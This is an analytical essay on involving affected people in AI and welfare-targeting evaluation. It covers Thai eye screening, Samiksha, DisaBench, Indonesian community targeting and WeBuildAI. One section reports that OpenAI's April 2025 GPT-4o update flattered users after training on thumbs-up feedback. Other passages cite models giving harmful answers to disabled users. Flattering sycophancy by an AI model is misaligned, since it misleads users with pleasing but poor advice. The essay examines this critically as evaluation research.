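In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images the clinics put through it as too poor to assess. Its designers had made it strict so that it would not produce unreliable results from poor photographs. But only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, and photographs taken in bright rooms came out worse. Slow internet also held up the queue. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 patients that day instead of the 200 they had expected.

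These were failures to cope with local conditions, and a laboratory could have tested for them with dim photographs and a slow connection. Someone would have needed to know that Thai clinics often lacked dark rooms, but they could have learned that from a visit, without a trial. Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare algorithm on live applications similarly exposed differences between real cases and the development data.

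When the system rejected a photograph, the study's rules required the patient to see an eye specialist at another facility, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. For some patients that meant a long journey and a day off work. Patients asked the nurses about this, and cared less about the system's accuracy than about whether they would have to go to the hospital. One nurse estimated that 40 to 50% declined to take part because they expected to be sent there. Some nurses began to discourage patients from joining, to spare them the trip.

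The strict rule reflected a real value, avoiding false reassurance for people with a dangerous eye disease, but it did not account for the burden of a needless referral. Testing accuracy only on photographs that the system agrees to assess cannot show that burden, because it excludes the patients who bear it. The system's logs would have shown the 21% rejection rate, but not that a rejected photograph could cost a patient a day's pay.

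Even so, the study does not separate the effect of observing the system in the clinics from the effect of listening to the nurses, who passed on what patients had told them. Interviews with patients before the launch might have revealed the worry about travel just as well. Nobody tested this, so the case shows that a field study can find a missing value, but not that a field study is necessary to find one.

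### When users like the fault

Large companies can now watch millions of people use a system for their own purposes, which gives them far more data than a clinic could provide. OpenAI had this advantage when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. The company's follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in more detail what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

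The new signal came from real people with real questions, but a thumbs-up records how an answer feels when the user reads it. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. He may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises his courage and a thumbs-down to one that questions the restaurant's accounts. If he loses the money a year later, nobody corrects the rating, so a system trained on many such ratings learns what people like to hear.

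The A/B tests on live users could not correct this because they relied on short-term approval, as the target did, and so left out the same thing. More data from real use would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

OpenAI's one warning before the launch came from some of its expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It weighed a few testers' unease against favourable test results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

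OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. Real use exposed the fault quickly, but only after the whole public had the model, and not through the measure OpenAI had relied on when deciding to release it. Users had posted examples of absurd praise and explained what was wrong with them, which the feedback buttons did not let them do.

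Consulting users beforehand might not have prevented the launch. People who enjoyed the flattery might have said so in an interview too, and the testers who sensed a problem were experts, not members of an affected community. OpenAI's remedies combined both kinds of test. It said it would add sycophancy to the evaluations that decide whether a model can launch, give more weight to testers' judgement even when the numbers look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.

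## What affected people notice that other testers miss

Developers can involve affected people in laboratory tests by asking them to write the questions, help set the criteria or score the answers. The Samiksha project, which tested chatbots on health questions in India, tried all three.

### From five interviews to four criteria

CIP, Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that pays people in India to produce data for AI, ran Samiksha between June and August 2025. The researchers planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers from the five health organisations, but soon made the interviews less structured. They drew eight topics from their notes, including maternal health and elderly care, and added a ninth for everything else.

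The 15 question writers then drafted about 50 questions each in their own language. They were told to write what they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and coordinators steered them away from anything that sounded like a textbook. In one Malayalam question, a woman whose daughter was born by Caesarean six years ago says everybody now thinks it is time for another child. She agrees, but she wants a normal delivery this time and asks about the difficulties and precautions. In a Hindi question, the older women of a household say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it, and the family asks what to do. A medical exam could cover both subjects but would probably leave out the relatives. They are much of the problem in the second question, because the family has to decide whether to contradict them or the doctors.

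Even so, people writing test questions do not ask quite what they would ask if they needed help. Hamna and colleagues found that the questions leaned towards less urgent matters and that the examples given to the writers influenced what they wrote. For instance, a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The team also had 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs, which the writers adapted into all three languages. The team left these out of the scoring, partly because many came from longer conversations and made little sense alone.

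Samiksha's score left out much of what the organisations had asked for. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, to reassure people without prescribing, and to consider the user's family. But the test gave each model one question and one chance to answer, so the researchers reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness without excess length. Almost any evaluator could have written that list without interviewing anyone. A chatbot that answered the Caesarean question by asking about the first birth would be following the organisations' advice, but could easily lose marks for an incomplete answer.

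The organisations also disagreed. One favoured reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. When the criteria are as general as "helpfulness", each scorer decides privately which kind of answer is better.

### Disagreement or noise?

Three language models answered all 810 questions: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, which is built for Indian languages. The 23 scorers marked answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion and explained their choices in voice notes. They also chose the better answer in each pair they compared. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, used as LLM judges, scored and compared the answers in the same way.

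The LLM judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people gave lower and more varied scores. People's scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with either judge's, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they show no such pattern. The correlation between the two judges' scores was about 0.40. For helpfulness, the correlation between people's scores and Sarvam-M's was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the paired comparisons, Llama 3.1 did worst with everyone, but people preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's.

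Hamna and colleagues conclude that the judges missed things that people noticed, such as missing information and clumsy language. But a low correlation can also arise because people score inconsistently. Statisticians describe the effect with this formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{people}} \times r_{\text{judges}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how closely the people's underlying view of the answers matches the judges' view. The other two terms measure how well one person's scores match another person's, and how well one judge's scores match another judge's. With 0.13 as the observed correlation and 0.40 for the judges, the result depends heavily on how well people agree:

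| Agreement among people (assumed) | Implied match between people's and judges' views |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 |

In the first row, people care about something that barely affects the judges' scores. In the last, people and judges largely agree, but inconsistent scoring hides the agreement. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and language models tend to share biases.

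The study's analysis compares people with machines and machines with each other, but not people with each other, so it cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Hamna and colleagues cite narrow confidence intervals as evidence of genuine disagreement. A narrow interval shows that the correlation is close to 0.13, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from inconsistent scoring. The researchers also treat the wider spread of people's scores as a sign of finer judgement, but inconsistent scoring would also widen the spread.

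### One community, two verdicts on GPT-5

*Samiksha*, a larger follow-up by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, extended the method to 11 languages and 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance. People scored 14 models, and this time two people scored some of the same answers. When the researchers ranked the models separately from each set of scores, the top three were the same, with moderate disagreement in the middle. So people's scores are not just noise, at least when averaged over many answers, though two people can still disagree about a single answer.

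The LLM judges ranked GPT-5 first of the 14 models, while native speakers who scored one answer at a time ranked it last. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox". But native speakers who compared two answers side by side ranked it second, so the human rankings differed between tasks almost as much as they differed from the LLM judges' ranking.

The form of the question may explain this. Two of the four measures used for single answers counted problems, such as excess length or poor word choice, and an answer with two or more problems got the lowest mark. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon, but a long answer may still look better than a thinner one when the two are compared. The differences in score were also small, since the best model averaged 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 3 and GPT-5 scored 0.25 less. A developer who wants to know which model a community prefers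 has to decide first whether to ask people to rate single answers or to compare them.

LLM judges can also learn some of what people notice. Bhat and colleagues gave two of the judges a few examples of answers on which two human scorers had fully agreed. The Sarvam-M judge's rank correlation with people rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in that judge's ranking. Part of the original gap between the judges and people therefore came from the judges' instructions.

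### Local knowledge and its limits

People's reasons for their scores are better evidence of missing values than the scores themselves. Bhat and colleagues examined 4,749 scored answers and found Bengali replies that assumed the user lived in Bangladesh. One reply, to a question about paying an electricity bill online, recommended Bangladeshi payment services instead of Indian ones. An LLM judge without information about where the user lives is unlikely to catch this error. It is more a mistake about the user's circumstances than a neglected value, and telling the model that the user lives in India might prevent it.

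Workshops with 11 experts from Indian civil society organisations came closer to identifying neglected values. The health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or home treatment alongside advice to see a doctor. Someone afraid of a diagnosis may choose the gentler option and delay care. A scorer who rewards completeness could easily count the extra suggestions as a strength. Finance experts said many answers assumed access to a bank, when most people in the communities they serve rely on informal sources of money. An organisation from Nagaland, in India's north-east, complained that models recommended technology courses to young people who generally hoped to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work. The experts were reporting other people's wishes, but they knew those people well enough to see what the answers had overlooked.

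The questions can still leave out the value that matters. One Malayalam question asks what legal protection and support a woman can get if her husband or family abuses her. It resembles CIP's example of the woman whose husband hits her, but gives no sign that she wants to keep him out of jail. A complete answer to the written question could still fail the woman in the example. The writer came from the right language community, but a general question about the law doesn't include what a particular woman is afraid of.

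Employees also have local knowledge. In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues involved users of an AI assistant in a manufacturing setting in benchmarking it. They report that the users' expertise allowed a more nuanced assessment and helped to improve the system. The complaint in the title is about the assistant's lack of knowledge, which doesn't necessarily mean it had the wrong aim. The assistant was already in use at work, so the users' stake and the real setting may both have contributed to these results.

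Ordinary users can help least with medical accuracy. Samiksha's first scorers found it hard to judge even when the instructions asked only for a general impression, though they felt more confident about clarity and relevance. The researchers had chosen not to write reference answers to check the scores against, because expert time is scarce and they thought many of the questions had no single correct answer. In the follow-up they replaced accuracy with trust, asking scorers whether they would believe the answer outright, check it first or want an expert to look at it. Trust is worth measuring, but scorers might trust a confident, mistaken answer about giving birth after a Caesarean. Doctors would still have to check the medical content, and Hamna and colleagues call for a separate expert review of accuracy and safety.

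### Harms that may take experience to recognise

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gave affected people more control over the criteria. The three Microsoft researchers wanted a test for harms to disabled people. Red teamers and disabled people first tried out several models. More than 100 disabled people, recruited through an employee network, then joined five online workshops. They described failures such as pity, advice to hide a disability, and worse answers after a user mentioned one.

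These reports became 12 categories of harm over five working sessions. A category stayed only if the team could observe it in models' answers and the disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful, so the contributors could in effect veto any category. The health organisations in Samiksha had no comparable power over the four criteria.

The team wrote 175 prompts, of which 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were attempts to provoke a harmful reply. Three models (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4) produced 525 answers. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each answer, and a fifth person settled the 143 disagreements. In the end, 23.6% of all answers were labelled harmful, as were 13.9% of the answers to ordinary questions.

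In one answer, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another case, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough list would make the fear worse for someone with agoraphobia, but a test of instruction following would give it the top score because it is what the user asked for.

Kim and colleagues argue that general-purpose evaluation systematically misses harms like this one, along with pity, because recognising them takes lived experience. Their direct evidence is that two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech detector, flagged 1% and 2% of the harmful answers, all in the stereotyping category. This evidence is weak, because such tools are designed to detect abuse, and a pitying answer is usually polite. It does not show what a general safety benchmark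 or a careful reader without a disability would have found. Almost anyone could see the danger in touching a hot pan, and a therapist would probably recognise the problem with the list.

The fifth person was the closest to an outsider, with experience of red teaming but not of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. In each of the 143 disputed cases, one annotator had said "harmful" and the other "safe", so the annotators' rate of "harmful" labels was 50%. The fifth person called 57 of these answers harmful, or 40%. The difference is in the direction the researchers expected, but it comes from one person who saw only disputed cases.

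The annotators also did not agree closely with one another. Their average kappa was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pity is one of the harms that supposedly take lived experience to recognise, but annotators with that experience agreed on it little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.09.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to real differences among disabled people, since the same guidelines led to better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. That is plausible, because one wheelchair user may find it patronising to be called inspiring and another may be pleased. If so, the annotators found that disabled people disagree about the value, which a developer should know, but they did not identify one correct standard that the model had broken. The figure for pity also comes from only 11 prompts, and the researchers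 who had helped define the categories were among the annotators.

### Insiders and outsiders looking at the same pictures

To find out whether insiders notice more, an evaluator needs outsiders to do the same task. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collecting over 65,000 judgements of real photographs and AI-generated images of six everyday things, including cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. One person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia looked at each image and answered questions such as which regions have similar objects. So one insider and two outsiders judged each image of a cooking pot "in Africa".

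The generated images showed Africa with rudimentary infrastructure and rural backgrounds, and Europe with cobbled alleys, far more often than the real photographs did. People in different places often disagreed about whether such stereotyped images represented a region. Hamna and colleagues, who cite the study as a reason to involve local people, say that outsiders were more likely to accept the stereotypes, while locals could judge from experience.

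This is better evidence than a comparison with a machine, because the images and questions stayed the same while the people changed. But only one person per region judged each image, so it is unclear whether a second person from the same region would have agreed. Africa is also too large to be one community, so a "local" judge may have been thousands of kilometres from the place pictured. And part of the local advantage is factual, because an outsider could learn from street photographs what cars in Nairobi look like. Hall and colleagues recommend asking people both inside and outside a region, and advise against settling disagreements by majority vote.

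Other researchers have asked communities to define what a good picture is. Hamna and colleagues cite workshops by Qadri and colleagues with South Asian communities, where participants' own measures gave richer insights than conventional scores. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues turned such views into checklists. Their 27 participants were blind and partially sighted people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Each group discussed images of two objects that mattered to it, such as a guide cane, a gold-bordered saree or a racing boat. The researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria from these discussions and asked GPT-4o to write its own for comparison.

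For the saree, the two checklists overlapped substantially. For the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch, GPT-4o's checklist required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. An image could have met that criterion while showing the wrong kind of device. The study shows that participants improved on GPT-4o's checklist, but not that only they could have done so. It did not ask sighted people to write a checklist, and a sighted evaluator might have caught the error by reading a product manual.

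The participants disagreed on 33% of the images. Johnson and colleagues therefore left out heavily contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. That made the checklists easier to apply, but anyone who later scores a model with them will not learn about the disagreement.

A good checklist also did not make GPT-4o a good judge. Given the community's criteria and 50 new images of each object, it agreed with a human on 78% to 88% of them. But most of the images were bad, and for five of the six objects, all but the guide cane, rejecting every image would have matched the human at least as often. For example, only 10% of the pictures of the mridangam, a South Indian drum, met every criterion, so rejecting them all would have been right 90% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. It was good at judging colours but bad at details such as whether braille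 dots formed valid characters, which matters a great deal to people who read by touch.

The study's clearest example of a value is the blind participants' preference for pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards. Real notetakers commonly have either a standard or a braille keyboard, so a picture of either is accurate, but the participants consistently preferred braille because it emphasises a culture of touch and fits their campaigns for more public spending on accessible technology. An evaluator could learn from photographs that both kinds exist, but would have to ask blind people which one they want the public to see.

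## Telling a different value from a mistake

The blind participants' preference for pictures of braille keyboards was clearly a matter of value. Most objections are harder to classify. Suppose a village says that a widow should receive a cash payment, although the government's formula puts her above the poverty line. The villagers may think that widowhood matters in its own right, in which case the formula has the wrong target. But they may also be wrong about how much money she has, or have decided when they were tired after a long evening, or have followed a village head who is her brother.

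Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) tested each of these explanations in an experiment in Indonesia, reported in *Targeting the Poor*. The government had good reason to help, because protests over who received money from an earlier cash programme had been so heated that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in that programme.

### Three ways to choose recipients

The experiment covered 640 subvillages, neighbourhoods of 54 households on average. Each chosen household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a day's wage. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, and the researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods of choosing them.

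A formula made the choice in 209 neighbourhoods. Government workers visited every household and recorded 49 indicators, such as what the walls were made of and whether the family had a motorbike. The formula used these to predict each household's consumption per person, with weights the government had estimated from older surveys. Economists call this a proxy means test. On average, the indicators explained 48% of the variation in consumption.

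In another 214 neighbourhoods, the villagers chose. A facilitator hung a string across the room to represent the range from poorest to richest, then drew cards with the households' names in random order. The villagers decided where each card belonged on the string. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and 45% of households attended. The last 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid method, in which the villagers ranked every household and the formula then picked from those near the bottom.

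An independent company had already surveyed 5,756 households about their consumption. The researchers counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line (about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices) received no payment, or one above it did. The formula got 30% of households wrong, and the villagers and the hybrid each got about 33% wrong. Most of the difference came from households near the line, and the villagers did at least as well as the formula among the very poorest. In simulations of a larger programme, the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate.

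"Error" here means disagreement with measured consumption. If villagers define poverty differently, choices based on their definition count as errors too, so the three-point gap cannot show whether they were mistaken.

Villagers were happier with the result of their own ranking. Complaint boxes collected 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood under the formula and 0.6 under the villagers' ranking. Households that looked at the final list also wanted fewer changes to it under the villagers' ranking, which suggests that they liked the list itself, though people may also have liked the idea that locals had decided.

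The villagers' method was also the cheapest, at $65 per village compared with $146 for the formula and $166 for the hybrid. Counting the value of the villagers' time raises these figures to $110, $153 and $213. The hybrid cost more than the villagers' method, was no more accurate and drew more complaints.

### Capture, fatigue and ignorance

To test whether a few people had steered the choice, Alatas and colleagues limited a random half of the meetings to at most seven people picked by the neighbourhood head. The error rate barely changed. The rates could also have been similar because leaders dominated the open meetings, so the researchers checked whether those meetings had favoured leaders and their relatives. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be paid than under the formula. Holding meetings in the daytime, when more women came, did not change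 the outcome either.

The random order of the cards made it possible to test for fatigue. The last household a meeting considered was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first, although chance alone would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. If the effect is real, fatigue would add about 2.8 points to the average error rate, because the average household comes up halfway through. That is nearly the whole gap between the villagers and the formula. The hybrid is evidence against concluding from error rates alone that the villagers needed shorter meetings, because its errors were about as common but did not increase later in the order.

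Villagers might also have known too little about each other. The researchers tested this with private rankings, which they had collected in the survey before anyone mentioned a payment. They estimated, in simplified form:

$$\text{villager's ranking} = \alpha + \beta_1 \times \text{consumption rank} + \beta_2 \times \text{formula rank} + \text{error}$$

If villagers knew nothing about consumption beyond what the formula captured, $\beta_1$ would be zero. It was 0.13, so when two households had the same formula score, villagers tended to rank the one that consumed more as richer. They had some extra information, but a coefficient this small is little evidence that they knew their neighbours' budgets well.

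The survey had also asked people to place their own household on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows how closely each method's final ranking matched four measures of who was poor, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure of who is poor | Formula | Villagers' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
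| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Tired or careless ranking should have weakened all four matches. Instead, the meetings' rankings matched consumption less closely and what people said in private more closely. The match with neighbours' rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbours who hear the same gossip can make the same mistakes. The match with people's ratings of themselves is harder to explain as a mistake, since they presumably know their own circumstances.

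### What the villagers counted as poverty

The researchers then looked for households that villagers ranked as poorer or richer than their consumption implied. At the same measured consumption, villagers at the meetings ranked households headed by widows about 11 percentiles lower than others. By a rough calculation from the study's estimates, they ranked a widow's household as if it consumed 42% less. The formula's rankings showed no such gap.

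In their private rankings, villagers also counted households as poorer when the head had little schooling or someone was disabled or seriously ill, and as richer when they kept more of their savings in a bank or had relatives among the local leaders. Alatas and colleagues conclude that villagers considered what a household could earn and how well it could survive a bad year, as well as what it currently spent.

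The result for widows may simply reflect errors in how surveys measure consumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that widows' households really consume 300,000 rupiah per person a month on average and other households 500,000, and that one of each reports 400,000. Because some reports are wrong, the best guess of true consumption might be 350,000 for the widow and 450,000 for her neighbour. Villagers who knew the true amounts and cared only about consumption would rank the widow lower. The analysis would then wrongly attribute to them a special concern for widows. The researchers raise a related doubt about schooling, which villagers may have used as a visible sign of low consumption.

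Large families are better evidence. They usually consume less per person, so the same measurement error would make villagers seem to rank them as poorer than their consumption per person implied. Instead, villagers at the meetings ranked them as richer, presumably because six people can share one roof and one stove. The ranking may reflect a belief about the cost of living more than a moral view, but it is still a good reason to doubt that consumption per person was the right target.

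The experiment also bears on whether finding such differences requires a field test. The formula and the meetings were both used in real villages with real money, so comparing them shows the effect of letting affected people decide, with the setting held constant. In private rankings given before they knew of any payment, villagers rated widows' households as poorer than their consumption implied, by about as much as the meetings did. A survey would therefore have been enough to reveal the villagers' view of widows. The trial added evidence about how people behave when there is money to hand out.

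However, only $3 was at stake, which may have been too little for a village head to bother cheating. The formula was also much simpler than a modern AI system. It had one stated target and produced one list, which neighbours who had known each other for years could check name by name. A chatbot user who dislikes an answer has no such list and may not be able to tell what the system's target was.

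*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, which comes closer to current technology, compares formulas and community choice with machine learning on mobile phone records in Bangladesh and Togo. The formulas were the most accurate, while the phone method was more cost-effective for programmes with small budgets and many households to screen. But any comparison of accuracy requires an agreed measure of poverty, so it cannot settle a dispute over what that measure should be.

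### Larger payments and other villages

*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the concern about small payments by examining two later Indonesian programmes. In one, an experiment let villages choose who would receive almost $1,000 over six years. In the other, village governments distributed pandemic aid to more than eight million households. Villagers again favoured the poor, though less precisely than an up-to-date formula would have, and again gave extra weight to widows.

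In the $1,000 experiment, the households that villagers chose were about 10% richer than those the formula chose, but their neighbours had privately ranked them as worse off. Satisfaction was also higher, although, unlike in the 2012 study, households shown the list did not ask for fewer changes. Four of the five researchers from 2012 took part in this work, so it is not an independent replication. The procedure also differed, because villagers started from a list that the formula had drawn up for about three-quarters of the places. Sumarto and colleagues had no comparison group or private rankings for the national programme, so they could not check whether the villagers' choices matched local ideas of poverty.

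*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) found capture in other Indonesian programmes. Families of formal leaders were eight percentage points more likely than others with the same consumption to have free health insurance meant for the poor. Families of informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were less likely to have it. The same researchers found no capture in the $1,000 experiment, perhaps because a leader's family can pass as average more easily than as destitute. They estimate that removing the formal leaders' advantage from the four programmes they studied would recover only about half a percentage point of the benefit that perfect targeting could bring. Tiny payments therefore don't explain the 2012 result, but that result doesn't rule out capture in other Indonesian programmes.

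Community choice did less well in Niger. *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) studied 318 villages where selected households were to receive about $20 a month for two years. In each village that used community choice, three five-person committees ranked households separately. The households picked by a consumption formula consumed 15% less than those picked by the committees. Unlike in Indonesia, the formula also matched villagers' views of who was poor about as well as the committees did.

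Several faults the Indonesian researchers had looked for appeared here. In two of the three committees, members' households were 14 to 20 points more likely to be selected than similar households. Each committee also tended to overlook poor families who were not well known in the village. Averaging the three rankings removed the second problem and reduced the members' advantage to about eight points. Villagers were no more satisfied with the committees than with the formulas, and those who received nothing were more likely to want a formula next time.

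Premand and Schnitzer also report that every method ended with a meeting where villagers could correct the list, and that villagers approved over 99% of the names. Field staff had the impression that people were reluctant to disagree in public. If a developer presents a finished design to a community and hears no objections, that is probably weak evidence that the community agrees with it.

The villages in Niger, where 85% of households were below the national poverty line, were poorer and more equal than those in Indonesia, which makes it harder for anyone to pick out the neediest. The result can also depend on how need is measured. *Targeting Social Safety Nets*, which covers nine programmes in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, reports that formulas were better than communities at reaching people with low consumption, but little better than communities, or even random selection,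 at reaching people short of food.

*How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025) found little evidence that villagers in Central Java, Indonesia, could tell who had recently fallen on hard times. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that neighbours know best. *Are our neighbors really that nosy?* (Trachtman) describes an early version of the study, in which members of 300 families ranked their neighbours by food spending, need and assets, and earned more money the more accurate they were. In a separate task, they ranked neighbours from poorest to richest, knowing that some of the poorest would receive a dollar.

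People knew something about each other's assets but less about spending. They declined to answer 43% of the time when asked whether particular families had suffered a recent misfortune, such as a poor harvest or a death, and otherwise did no better than guessing. Their choice of who was poorest closely followed their beliefs about assets, with a correlation of 0.89.

This makes the villagers' ranking of widows harder to interpret. Villagers know who is a widow even if they don't know what she spends, so they might use widowhood to guess at consumption, just as the formula uses walls and motorbikes, and their guesses could be wrong. The 2012 study cannot rule this out because it did not collect villagers' estimates of consumption separately, but Trachtman's method could. If villagers believe that a widow spends as much as her neighbour and still put her first for help, they are expressing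 a value. If they put her first only because they think she spends less, they share the government's target and disagree about how much she spends.

### When people ask for little

Objections can be hard to interpret, but philosophers have worried more about people who do not object. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive because the fox has, without thinking about it, come to want only what he can get. People who adapt in this way can give good ratings to a system that serves them badly.

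In a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers called their own health poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had learned not to see their condition as something to complain about.

The Indonesian data contain a weak example of this. Neighbours rated widows' households as much poorer than their measured consumption implied, but the households' ratings of themselves showed no clear gap from consumption. The widows may have grown used to having less, or they may have known that they were managing and that their neighbours underrated them, much as some disabled people object to pity. The data fit both explanations, so a tester needs some other reason to prefer one.

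Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them what they could expect. Afterwards they protested and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as the ability to be well nourished, whether or not people demand them.

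Overriding what people say they want still needs its own justification. An expert can say "they have only adapted" about any preference the expert dislikes, and the person concerned will find that very hard to disprove. Modest wishes can also be sensible. A woman who wants protection from her husband without sending him to prison may have resigned herself to violence, or she may have worked out, better than any adviser, what prison would do to her children and her income. Nobody can tell which from the request alone. Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should provide the option and leave people free to decline it. For a chatbot, that would mean telling the woman about protection orders and prosecution, then helping with the one she chooses.

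The change in the women of Andhra Pradesh is better evidence of adaptation than their earlier silence, because they rejected their old view themselves once they knew more. Adaptation also gives more reason to doubt reports of satisfaction than to doubt complaints. If people expect little and object anyway, the fault is probably at least as bad as they say. In a randomised comparison, low expectations should be about equally common in every group, so they are unlikely to explain why Indonesian villagers complained less about one method than another. But they could still reduce complaints about every method.

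### Checks for a reported objection

Most of these checks need the objectors' help. Matias and Price, who write about involving the public in testing AI, likewise say that participation can improve parts of an evaluation, including measurement and interpretation.

1. Supply the fact that the objectors may lack, and ask again. If villagers drop their objection on learning that the widow owns several rice fields, they were probably mistaken about her wealth. If they still want her paid, the objection is more likely to be about values.
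2. Ask what people believe separately from what they want. "Who spends least?" and "Who should get help?" can have different answers.
3. Compare the objection with a record that is independent of the system's target. Allow for errors in the record too, since they can make an accurate observation look like an unusual value.
4. Repeat the exercise with fresh people and in a different order. A preference that appears only in the second hour may be fatigue.
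5. Find out who gains, and ask people in private. An objection that benefits the person leading the discussion, and that nobody repeats alone, deserves less weight.
6. When nobody objects, find out whether people knew what else they could have had and whether they felt free to say no.
7. Before setting a preference aside as adaptive, write down what evidence would show that it is not. If nothing could, the tester is only substituting one set of values for another.

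## What co-design and living labs have shown

Several of these checks require going back to the same people, which a one-off workshop doesn't allow. In longer co-design projects, the people a system will affect help set its goal, look at what follows from that goal, and can then change their minds. In a living lab, they may also use the resulting system in their daily lives.

### Building a goal for a food charity

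412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, moves surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher chooses a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance fairness against driving distance.

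For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working on this trade-off with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each participant built a model of how they would allocate food, and the models then voted on every donation.

The researchers began by choosing which facts the models could use. They drew on earlier interviews about fair allocation at the same charity, which Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had studied in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They chose the eight factors that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed: travel time, the recipient's size, local poverty, income and access to fresh food, the type of donation, and how recently and how often the recipient had received food. Affected people had also said it mattered how fast an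 organisation could hand food out. The target left this out before anyone had voted, though size may partly stand in for it.

Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, explaining aloud which should get the food. A program used their choices to estimate a set of weights $\beta_i$ for each participant $i$, so that a recipient with factors $x$ had the value

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

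The method multiplies each factor by its weight and adds up the results. It allows for some inconsistency, because people do not always choose the option they value more.

In a second session, 15 participants wrote their own rules, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model. Finally, all 15 answered 50 new comparisons and saw how well the learned model and their own rules had predicted their answers, including every case where the two disagreed. Before being told which was which, ten participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

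Among the 14 people with full results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules predicted 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56%. Eight participants had left before they could compare two models of their own views, but the final algorithm still counted votes from their learned models.

### What participants revised

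One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. When he wrote his rules, he decided that size should not matter, then checked whether he could follow that rule in new comparisons.

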